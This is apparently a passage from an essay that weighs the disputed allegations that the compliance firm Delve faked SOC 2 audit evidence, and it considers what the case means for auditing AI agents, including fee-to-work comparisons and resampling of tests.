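In March, an anonymous writer accused the company Delve of faking compliance (deepdelver, 2026). The post alleges that Delve invented evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks, and told clients they were fully compliant when they had skipped major requirements.

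Delve's founders deny this. The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at MIT, reports that they called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Delve has also attributed similarities between its clients' reports to standard templates. This is plausible up to a point, because many companies use the same cloud services and describe the same controls. Identical wording about a control is therefore weak evidence of fraud, but identical test results from different companies would be much harder to explain.

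Delve is no longer part of Y Combinator, although one of its founders described this as "parting ways", and Inc. reports that clients including Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to competitors. These reactions from investors and customers do not show that the allegations are true. According to Analytics Drift, no regulator had taken formal action by 4 April. In May, the law firm Jackson Lewis's Workplace Privacy Report still described the situation as unfolding.

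If the Delve allegations are true, the clients may suffer more than the auditors. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face liability and regulatory exposure themselves. A client that honestly believed its report could be penalized for someone else's breach. That risk would give clients a reason to choose auditors more carefully, but it would deter a dishonest auditor only if clients could recover their losses from the auditor.

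The dispute is relevant to agents because the AICPA now offers SOC 2 together with AIUC-1, the partnership that Bramwell reported in October. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA opened a consultation on changes to the SOC 2 criteria that same month. Better criteria could improve what auditors look for, but they would not help when an auditor doesn't check at all, as is alleged in this dispute and was established in Gujarat.

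SOC 2 reports are also harder for outsiders to check than website certificates. Companies usually share them only with customers who agree to keep them confidential, so a customer who sees one report would not notice if a hundred others were the same. Ayer only had to search the public logs, whereas the case against Delve began with an anonymous writer and documents whose meaning the company disputes. An accounting body or AIUC could collect every report, compare them, and repeat a random fifth of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

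A customer can compare the price of an audit with the work it is supposed to include. In Gujarat, audit fees below the cost of taking the measurements were an early sign that auditors were not taking them. For the email agent, reading 299 randomly chosen emails at a minute each takes about five hours, not counting the time needed to compare them with the gateway's log. If the supplier's whole audit took an afternoon, the customer has reason to ask which emails the auditor read.
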